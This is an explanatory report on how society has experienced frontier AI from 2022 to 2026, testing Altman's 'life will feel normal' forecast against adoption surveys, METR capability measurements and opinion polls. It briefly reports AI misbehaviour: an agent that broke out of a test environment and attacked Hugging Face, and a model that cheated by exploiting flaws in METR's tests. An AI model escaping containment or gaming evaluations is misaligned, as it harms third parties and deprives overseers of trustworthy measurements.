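# How Society Has Experienced the Spread of Frontier AI, 2022–2026

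## The prediction that life will feel normal, and how to test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given date, and the products that companies build on them. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals are forms of generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and other content on request.

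OpenAI and its competitors are trying to build systems far more capable than chatbots. OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since early 2024 that daily life will still feel largely familiar and manageable when such systems arrive. Nobody can fully test this normalcy prediction yet, because nobody has built superintelligence. But AI has improved very fast since 2022, and hundreds of millions of people have used it, so the first four years provide a partial test.

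### What Altman and OpenAI predicted

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman said that AGI "will change the world much less than we all think", and he said the same of jobs. He made this prediction even though he expected AGI in the "reasonably close-ish future". Tangermann noted in *Sam Altman Says Human-Tier AI Is Coming Soon* that other people at Davos were predicting dramatic job losses from generative AI, starting that year.

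Altman gave a reason in December 2024 at The New York Times's annual DealBook Summit, in an interview published as *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024). He said AGI would "matter much less" than people think, according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence*. The Verge quotes him as saying that economic disruption would come later than people expect because "there's a lot of inertia in society". He said little might change in the first two years or so, and after that "maybe a lot changes". He was therefore forecasting a delay, and only for AGI. McKay's *OpenAI's Altman* reports that he placed the greatest dangers later, in a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

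Six months later, Altman made the same calm prediction about superintelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had popularised the word "singularity" for an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman used the word for a change without such a break. He argued that people get used to each advance. They marvel that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, soon start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel, and in this way "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He pictured progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back, so living through it would probably "feel impressive but manageable". As evidence, he asked readers to remember how a prediction of near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what the five years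 had been like.

OpenAI took up the claim as a company on 6 November 2025, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It wrote that machines had passed the popular version of the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and that daily life "just kept going". It forecast that day-to-day life "will still feel surprisingly constant" through several years of rapid progress, because society and technology adapt to each other and because "the way we live has a lot of inertia even with much better tools". Altman returned to the theme on 11 December, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). He thought OpenAI would almost certainly build superintelligence within another decade, and wrote that, in one sense, daily life and what matters most to people "will change very little".

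### What they concede

Altman and OpenAI attach large exceptions to the prediction that life will feel normal. In June 2025 Altman expected "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away". He thought the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, but were likely to be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in other ways that still matter a great deal. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2025 that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways" and that the basic socioeconomic contract might have to change. It also described two futures, one in which AI spreads like earlier technologies and one in which superintelligence spreads at unprecedented speed, and did not expect typical regulation to achieve much in the second. The line in *Ten years* about daily life changing very little begins with "I expect the future to feel weird".

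Altman predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families, be creative, play games and swim in lakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people in 1000 BCE did all of those things too. He is right that this bar is too low to be useful, because a forecast that fits both the Bronze Age and the smartphone age could be wrong only if humanity collapsed. "Surprisingly constant" and "manageable" are stronger claims, and those are the ones worth testing.

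The prediction also depends on what AGI means. OpenAI's founding charter referred to automating the great majority of intellectual labour, but The Verge observed in 2024 that Altman was using the term for something less ambitious and "superintelligence" for the old meaning. If AGI comes to mean a weaker system, its arrival will change less almost by definition. Altman also has interests at stake. Beebom cites analysts who suspected him of playing down AGI to end OpenAI's exclusive technology-sharing arrangement with Microsoft, its main investor at the time. His forecast could still be right, but his interests are a reason to rely on data from people who do not sell AI.

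He has more recently put a condition on the good outcome. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, arguing that systems vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. *The Gentle Singularity*, by contrast, closes with the wish that humanity pass "uneventfully through superintelligence".

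### Four claims inside "normal"

"Life will feel normal" can mean at least four things, and any of them can hold while another fails.

One version of the prediction is that daily routines change little. Routines include how people spend their hours, where they look for information, whom they turn to for advice, and how they work and study. Time-use records or usage data would count against this version if they showed a large part of the population moving hours of each day to AI, or giving up a habit that nearly everyone had before 2022. Adoption, the share of people who use AI at all within a stated period, is weak evidence that routines have changed, because someone who asks a chatbot two questions a week counts as an adopter even though her routine is the same.

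A person can feel overwhelmed even if her routine hasn't changed, or fine after it has changed completely, so the claim that people experience the change as manageable needs its own evidence. That evidence comes mostly from surveys of felt change, meaning whether people say AI has altered their own lives. Large shares of people reporting that they cannot cope, or that they have lost control over something they care about, would count against the claim. Reports of big changes would not be enough, since Altman predicted that the change would feel impressive as well as manageable. If he is right that wonders soon become routine, people will report calm as readily after a large change as after a small one, and only a comparison with behaviour can show how large the change was. It also matters whom a survey covers. Altman's essay described "us" as accustomed to AI, but Mowshowitz doubted that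 this included most people in the United States, let alone the world.

In a third sense, life stays normal if national statistics for employment, unemployment, output per hour and economic growth stay on their pre-ChatGPT trends. A departure larger than the usual ups and downs would count against this, especially if it were concentrated in occupations with high estimated AI exposure, meaning that current AI could do or assist with much of their work. The concentration matters because interest rates and recessions also affect the totals. Totals can also hide large effects. If firms keep their staff but stop hiring beginners, total employment may barely change for years while one age group struggles to find work.

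Finally, "normal" can mean that institutions adapt in time. Schools, courts, regulators, employers and the AI companies' own safety teams would have to change their rules before serious harm occurs, or at least soon enough to contain it. Cases where a rule or safeguard was replaced only after it failed would count against this claim. In July 2026, for example, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an open platform for AI developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Such a failure is evidence about how well institutions are adapting, even if it changed almost no one's daily life.

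Altman and OpenAI are most confident about routines and about how the change will feel. They hedge on the economy, and labour statistics could hardly stay on trend if whole classes of jobs disappeared. Their hope for institutions depends on unfinished work, such as solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want over the long term.

Averages over a whole country are also a poor measure of pace, which is where Altman differs from people who expect a shock. He agrees that the gradual changes will amount to "something big" after a few decades. The useful test is therefore whether abrupt change has happened anywhere, meaning a break from the earlier trend within months, after which an established practice no longer works as it did. A company that moves a tenth of its customer calls to a chatbot every year will end up transformed, but the change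 is not abrupt because the company has time to retrain people and fix mistakes. A fashion that sweeps through offices in a month but leaves the work as it was does not count either. A teacher who finds within one term that a take-home essay no longer shows what the student can do has met abrupt change. Abrupt change in one field would not refute a forecast about life in general. If it happened in several fields that many people depend on, "surprisingly constant" would be true only for people outside those fields.

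### What the companies released, and how fast ability grew

The ChatGPT of 2022 gave one reply at a time and made frequent mistakes. Altman now calls it a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. By 2025 companies were offering AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In 2026 new models came so quickly that outside testers could not keep up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol on 17 November. OpenAI compared the two new models with Claude Fable 5.2, from its rival Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

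Some at OpenAI think AGI has already come. At the September launch, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back and date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts his view with that of independent researchers, who attribute Astra's record scores partly to special software around the model. Altman's Davos prediction can already be tested directly if Brockman is right, but if the sceptics are right, the world has seen only the lead-up to AGI.

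METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a more concrete measure of ability, the 50% task-completion time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for p(t), the agent's probability of success on a task that takes a human expert time t. The horizon is the task length h at which p(h) = 0.5. It expresses the difficulty of tasks the agent can manage as the time they take a human expert; the agent itself usually finishes several times faster.

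METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January and put GPT-4's at about 3.5 minutes. OpenAI's o3, which METR first measured in April 2025, reached around 110 minutes on the original set. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours. The increase from GPT-4 to Mythos is more than 270-fold, or about eight doublings in three years. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of the results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it then had, so the Mythos figure is best read as a lower bound.

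METR also cautions that an agent with a two-hour horizon cannot do everything a person can do in two hours. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a new hire or freelancer, and the tasks have detailed instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) also reported in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

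METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. Gains on tasks that a computer can check continued at an exponential pace, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

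Researchers dispute how much of this growth reaches ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle there at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict if extended. So if society seems calm, the reason may be diffusion lag, the delay between a technology becoming able to do something and its wide use for that purpose, or it may be that AI is less capable at messy everyday work than the tests suggest. I expect both play a part.

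### Altman's revision of August 2026

Altman now says that he misjudged the speed himself. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", as TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* reports. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that when GPT-4 came out, he had thought that "very quickly after that there was going to be much more disruption", with software businesses "up for grabs right away", according to CTech. That did not happen, and he blamed the economy's inertia, because people keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way. He was grateful for this, because it would make the transition "smoother and slower", but said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long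 Time* reports.

This admission seems at odds with his earlier public statements. Less than a year after GPT-4, he told an audience at Davos that AGI would change the world less than people think, and by December 2024 he was citing inertia as the reason. The admission and the earlier statements could both be true if he expected upheaval among software companies and little disruption nearly everywhere else. Either way, the August remarks support the prediction for the period so far, and they come from someone who says he expected faster change.

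He also offered a second explanation, which is in tension with the first. AI has not had its "iPhone moment", he said, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. The technical pieces exist, but nobody has yet put them into a product that changes how people use computers, and "this is mostly a product failure". He admitted that he still works through his own email the old way, although he has a better way to do it. If habit holds people back, change should stay slow even as AI gets much better, but if the products are at fault, a good one could move a great many people within months. The Next Web notes that he did not say how far off he now puts the disruption, or which of OpenAI's forecasts he considers wrong. On 1 December 2026 he again predicted acceleration, telling an Amazon Web Services conference that what people expect AI to do will have "totally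 changed" by the end of 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026).

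## How far AI has spread, and how deeply people use it

By May 2026, about 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and workers used it during about 6% of all the hours they worked, according to one survey. Figures on depth of use (how often people use AI and for what share of their working hours) matter more than adoption figures for testing Altman's forecast, but they are scarcer and rougher.

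### What the surveys count

In the winter of 2025–26, estimates of the share of Americans who use AI ranged from 13% to 64%, mostly because pollsters asked about different things. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults about chatbots for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) counts anyone who used any AI tool in the past month. Gallup asked 23,717 employees about AI at work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record* (2026). Gallup's broadest category includes people who use it only a few times a year, as KSL noted when it reported an earlier round.

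The most detailed source is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then the same about use outside the job. Neither question specifies a time period. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes the combined share as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

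| Who counts as a user | Asked of | When | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI tools in the past month | All adults | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | 64% | Verasight |
| Uses generative AI for any purpose | Adults 18–64 | Feb 2026 | 58% | FRED |
| Uses AI at work, if only a few times a year | Employees | Feb 2026 | 50% | Tech Newsday |
| Uses chatbots | All adults | Feb 2026 | 49% | Pew Research Center |
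| Uses chatbots for tasks at work | Employed adults | Feb 2026 | 38% | Pew Research Center |
| Uses AI at work at least a few times a week | Employees | Feb 2026 | 28% | Tech Newsday |
| Uses chatbots daily | All adults | Feb 2026 | 24% | Pew Research Center |
| Uses AI at work daily | Employees | Feb 2026 | 13% | Tech Newsday |

Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. The RPS leaves out Americans over 64, who use AI less than younger people, and this pushes its figure above Pew's. Executives report much higher use. Knowledge at Wharton's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025) found that 82% of the business leaders surveyed used generative AI every week and 46% every day. Some people also encounter AI without being counted as users. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than said they use chatbots.

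"Ever used" is the loosest wording. It still counts someone who tried ChatGPT only once, in 2023, so the figure can hardly fall even if many people lose interest.

According to Pew, 49% of American adults use chatbots, about half of them several times a week or less. Of all adults, 8% use them about once a day, 12% several times a day, and 4% "almost constantly". Roughly one adult in six therefore uses them several times a day or more. The most common purpose is searching for information (42% of adults), followed by work. About a quarter use chatbots for fun and a quarter for making or editing images, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

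### The curves since 2023

In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who reported using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. By 2026, Google's Gemini had reached 24%, Microsoft's Copilot 17% and Anthropic's Claude 6%.

The RPS has run since 2020 but has included questions about generative AI only since August 2024, when 44.6% of working-age adults said they used it. The share rose every quarter after that, reaching 54.5% a year later and 61.8% by May 2026. This gain of close to ten points a year is about the same as in Pew's last two ChatGPT figures. The number of users grew roughly linearly over these years, while the abilities that METR measures grew exponentially.

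The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) put adoption in August 2024 at 39.4%. Bick and his colleagues later revised that figure up by about five points, so comparing the original with current figures overstates growth. Estimates of weekly ChatGPT use in late 2024 differ by more. In the RPS, 19% of respondents had used it in the previous week, while Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* puts weekly use at 10% of the US population just under two years after release, rising to 30% about six months later. Epoch's base includes children, which explains only part of the difference.

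OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in December 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide, reported that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by February 2026. The later figure covers several companies, so the two do not show a single trend.

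### Firms are behind their own workers

The US Census Bureau surveys a large panel of businesses about AI every two weeks, and finds much lower rates of use than surveys of individuals do. The share of firms using AI was 3.7% in December 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculated that adoption across firms of all sizes rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the share fell from nearly 14% to under 12% in the summer of 2025. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, took this as a sign of a major slowdown, but the dip looks minor against the whole series.

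The Bureau then changed its question. Allen gives about 18% of firms for the end of 2025, but that figure comes from the new method, so the increase from the older series isn't evidence of growth.

In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 18% of firms had adopted any AI at all. Part of the gap arises because a shop with three employees and a bank with 200,000 each count as one firm, so the firm figure mostly describes small businesses. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, offer another explanation, that employees bring in tools before management does. They quote the head of Box, a cloud storage company, who remembers office workers opening Box accounts in the early 2010s without their IT departments. If they are right, the inertia that Altman describes belongs more to organisations than to the people in them.

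Firms that have adopted AI also differ greatly in how heavily they use it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers by usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) per active user as typical firms do, and the gap is widening. The figures are OpenAI's own and cover only its customers, and longer answers are not necessarily more useful.

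### Faster than the computer and the internet?

The claim that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology rests largely on work by Bick and his colleagues, whose method is simple enough to check.

In October 1984 the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, began asking workers "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" Bick and colleagues reused that question almost word for word, replacing the computer with generative AI. They then plotted the share of people using each technology against the years since its first mass-market product, which they dated as follows: the IBM PC in August 1981 for the personal computer (PC), the opening of the network to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI.

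According to initial estimates, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI after two years. The PC reached 20% after three years and took about 12 years to reach 39%. The internet reached 20% after two years and took about five years to reach 39%.

The size of AI's lead depends on the starting dates. The economists note that counting the PC from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale, would make 1984 its seventh year and widen AI's lead. If generative AI were instead dated from 2020, when people could already use text generators, the late-2024 figure would belong to its fourth year. The internet reached a similar level in its fifth year, so AI would keep its lead over the PC but lose most of its lead over the internet. The economists say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

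Cost is the more serious problem with this comparison. A family had to buy an expensive machine to have a PC in 1984, and needed a modem and a subscription to use the internet in 1996. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. By 2022 about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in homes with internet access, so AI benefited from the earlier spread of both technologies. This advantage appears mainly outside work, where 34% used generative AI after two years, compared with 5% for the PC after three. At work, where the employer paid for the computer, the shares were almost equal, at 27% and 25%.

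The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which uses revised data, concludes that AI has spread faster than the PC at work too. By May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the RPS team. However, people may adopt a free product that is only slightly useful, while a firm that paid for computers in 1984 presumably expected a good deal from them. Bick and colleagues similarly warn that equal adoption does not mean equal benefit.

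The older surveys counted users but did not record how many hours they used the technology. A secretary who typed on a word processor all day in 1984 and a manager who asks ChatGPT for one email a week each count as one user. Early computer users may have depended on their machines far more than AI users do now, and these curves would not show it.

### From users to hours

In May 2026, about 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, more than the headline figure of half of adults. Among employed adults, 45% used it for their jobs, and 39% had done so in the previous week. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the RPS estimate that AI assisted 6.3% of work hours. If everyone worked a 40-hour week, that would average a little over six hours for each person who used AI at work that week, or about an hour and a quarter a day.

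The estimate is rough because people report their AI use in ranges. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that users say whether they used AI on one, several or all of their workdays, and whether they used it for less than 15 minutes a day, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more. Someone who worked five eight-hour days and chose "every workday" and "15 minutes to 1 hour" used AI for 1.25 to 5 hours, or 3% to 12.5% of their work week. Summing everyone's lower and upper bounds gives a range for the whole economy, which was 1% to 7% of work hours in late 2024.

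Between the second half of 2024 and May 2026, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of work hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Dividing the second share by the first implies that the average user's AI time rose from roughly 5.8 to 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week, so most of the growth in hours came from new users. People who joined late may be lighter users, which could hide increased use among those who started early. Still, neither the share of workers using AI nor the time each user spent on it grew nearly as fast as the models' capabilities.

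The RPS counts the time a person spends actively using AI, so it misses most of the work when an AI agent runs for an hour after a two-minute instruction. This weakness will get worse if workers hand over more tasks in this way, because assisted hours could stay flat while AI does much more of the work.

Depth also varies across kinds of work. In the RPS team's task data, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. The team also showed people the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helps with. Fewer than 3% of tasks have more than half of the people who do them using AI, and no task exceeds 70%. The team calls this adoption "widespread but shallow", which fits Altman's prediction well. People doing nearly identical jobs make opposite choices about using AI. Experience explains some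 of the difference, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so adoption may deepen.

### Who is not using it

AI use in the United States varies with age, education, pay and sex. In Pew's 2026 survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. In 2024, about 40% of workers with a degree used generative AI on the job, compared with 20% of those without one, almost exactly the pattern for computers in 1984. Better-paid workers also used it more. Men used it more than women, although women had used computers more than men because so many women were secretaries.

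Managers have since moved further ahead of other workers in using AI. The share of managers using it for work rose from 49.6% to 71.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks and 10.4% of licensed practical nurses use it. The type of work does not fully explain these differences. AI could in principle assist with much of what medical secretaries do, yet only 16.8% use it, compared with 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers. Privacy rules limit AI use among people who handle patients' records.

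Europe is behind the United States in using generative AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found in 2025 that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months. That figure isn't directly comparable with the RPS figure because the age range and the question differ, but *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps using surveys of workers and firms on both sides of the Atlantic. Differences in the make-up of the workforce and the mix of firms account for an important share of these gaps. Adoption is also correlated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

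Within the EU, 49% of highly educated people had used generative AI, against 22% of the least educated. In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) compared the two technologies by matching each country's AI use in 2025 to the year when its internet use was at a similar level. Watanabe objected to comparing them by years since launch because that mixes how fast a technology spreads with how unequally it spreads. In Spain, 37.9% used generative AI in 2025 and 36.6% used the internet in 2003. The gap between the most and least educated Spaniards was 56 points for the internet and 30 for AI. In 15 of the 16 countries that could be matched, the gap in percentage points was smaller for AI.

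The direction of that result is believable, but its size is doubtful. Matching dropped most of the countries where the internet spread early. The least educated group also includes teenagers still at school, who use AI heavily. In Czechia, 47% of that group used it, compared with 35% of everyone. When Watanabe adjusted for the mix of education levels, the difference shrank from about 28 points to 10 or 11, though the adjustment covered only seven or eight countries. The study has a single author and no verifiable advance plan.

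Differences between rich and poor countries are far larger. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than 50% of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Anthropic's records of Claude use show a similar gap. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to that population. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Claude is one product and many of its users are programmers, so the exact ratios may not hold for ChatGPT. Where nine in ten people have not used AI, the period since 2022 provides little evidence of what living with it is like.

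## What people say AI has changed

Pollsters ask people what change they have felt from AI less often than they ask what people expect it to do in the coming years, how worried they are about it, and whether they think it is good for society. Worry and felt change do not always go together. A retired man who has never opened a chatbot may dread what AI will do to the country, while an accountant who drafts every letter with it may hardly think about it. Altman's word "manageable" refers to felt change, so a poll in which most people call AI dangerous does not show whether he is right.

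### How many people feel a change

In February 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,741 American voters to compare their lives with a few years before. In its report, *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 58% said AI had made their lives "noticeably different", including 23% who said "very different" and 36% who said "somewhat different" (the parts exceed the total because of rounding). Another 34% said AI had not yet significantly altered their daily experience.

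A month later, Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults and asked how much AI currently affected their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 21% answered "a lot", 29% "some", 30% "only a little" and 17% "not at all". Quinnipiac's sample is more trustworthy because its interviewers dialled random numbers, whereas Change Research gives only a "modeled" margin of error. Still, the shares giving the strongest answer are close, at 23% and 21%. About one American in five says that AI has changed daily life a great deal. Whether the total reporting a change is half or closer to 60% depends on how people describe a small change.

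When Quinnipiac asked the same question in April 2025, 21% also said "a lot". Between the two polls, "some" fell from 32% to 29% and "not at all" rose from 14% to 17%, shifts too small to mean much (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Over the same eleven months, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Altman's view that people absorb each advance and stop noticing it could explain why the answers barely changed as use grew. The steady answers also fit the shallow use that the Real-Time Population Survey found, because a person who adds a few questions a week has little to report.

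Groups that use AI more are not always more likely to say it has changed their lives. College graduates use AI far more than other Americans, yet 58% of graduates and 59% of non-graduates told Change Research that their lives were different. Men have used AI more than women at work, but women were slightly more likely to report a change (61% to 56%). Respondents who avoid AI still encounter it, and they complained that companies had forced it on them, particularly through search engines. One woman had switched her search engine and email provider to get away from it. Only age closely matches use, with 71% of voters under 35 saying AI had changed their lives, compared with 47% of those 65 and older.

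Among voters who felt AI had changed their lives, 37% told Change Research that the change was mostly negative, 33% said it was mostly positive, and 28% put it somewhere in the middle. About a fifth of all voters therefore think AI has already made their lives worse, and nearly as many think it has made them better.

In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, the benefits people reported from chatbots were practical. Of all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. The figures for how informed they are were almost the same. On creativity, 21% saw a gain and 11% a loss. But only 8% said chatbots made them happier and 5% less happy, while 36%, or roughly three-quarters of chatbot users, saw no effect either way. The results for relationships were similar, with 6% reporting help and 7% harm. For most users, then, AI has changed how they get things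 done but has not changed their happiness or relationships, at least as far as they can tell. None of these surveys included a question about whether people feel they are coping, which would test "manageable" directly.

### Expecting a transformation that has not arrived

In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, conducted from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 53% said AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years, and 34% said "some". In the same poll, 53% said AI was not very or not at all useful in their day-to-day lives. Twelve percent found it very useful, and 29% had no use for it.

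If 87% of voters expect at least some change and 53% find AI of little use, at least 40% hold both views. These views are compatible because the first question was about how "we" will live in the next few years, while the second was about the respondent's own day now. AI can also change a person's life without being useful to them. In the same poll, eight in ten voters were extremely or very concerned that AI was eroding trust in what people see and hear in the news and on social media, and a voter can lose that trust without ever using ChatGPT.

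In 2023, 43% of voters told Fox News that AI would change our lives a lot within a few years. Three years later, 21% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot. The comparison is loose because the pollsters asked different populations different questions, and a person may think society has changed a lot even if her own day has not. Even so, fewer people seem to have experienced a big change than expected one, and more people expect one now than in 2023.

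Expectations are also more negative than experience. In the Change Research poll, 70% thought AI would make their lives significantly different in five years. Of those, 43% expected mostly negative changes and 25% mostly positive ones. That gap of 18 points compares with four points for changes that had already happened. About one in five of those who described their expectations in their own words mentioned job losses or wealth concentrating among the technology's owners.

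### The mood since 2021

In the longest-running American survey series on how people feel about AI, Pew asks whether its increased use in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Another 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited. Most of the rise in concern among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned kept rising, and in 2026 it reached a majority, 55%, for the first time.

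In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, Americans overall were about as likely in 2026 as in 2023 to say that AI does more harm than good, but young adults had become more likely to say so. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the overall share was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among people aged 18 to 29, it was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

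Quinnipiac recorded the steepest rise, with the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives going from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share who expected more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the increase could have come from people making up their minds. Because Quinnipiac asks what AI "will do", the answers are forecasts, though newspapers can easily read them as reports of harm already suffered. In the 2025 poll, 59% of adults in households earning less than $50,000 expected more harm than good, while 60% of those in households earning more than $200,000 expected more good than harm (Quinnipiac University, 2025).

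Americans also think AI is moving fast. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected and 8% said slower. In October, 64% of adults told AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling partnership with the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Pew had found 63% in February, so the figure barely changed despite the summer's news about rogue agents and paused training runs.

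### Bad for society, all right for me

Americans rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. When asked about themselves, 50% said it was good and 49% said it was bad, but 15% called it extremely bad for them and only 3% called it extremely good.

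Other polls show the same gap between views of AI's effects on people's own lives and on society. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports on another Fox News poll, from November 2025, in which half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years and 31% expected it to harm them personally. The University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC) found a similar pattern in 2025, described in *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*.

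Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April 2026 poll of 1,001 voters, in which 30% said AI hurts their personal lives, 26% said it helps and 43% saw no difference. Asked about "people's daily lives", 38% said it hurts and 33% said it helps. Those who said it hurts therefore outnumbered those who said it helps by 4 points for their own lives and 5 points for people's daily lives. The margin was 15 points for the national economy, 35 for job creation and 50 for privacy. People who call AI bad for "society" may therefore be thinking mostly of jobs and privacy rather than other people's daily lives.

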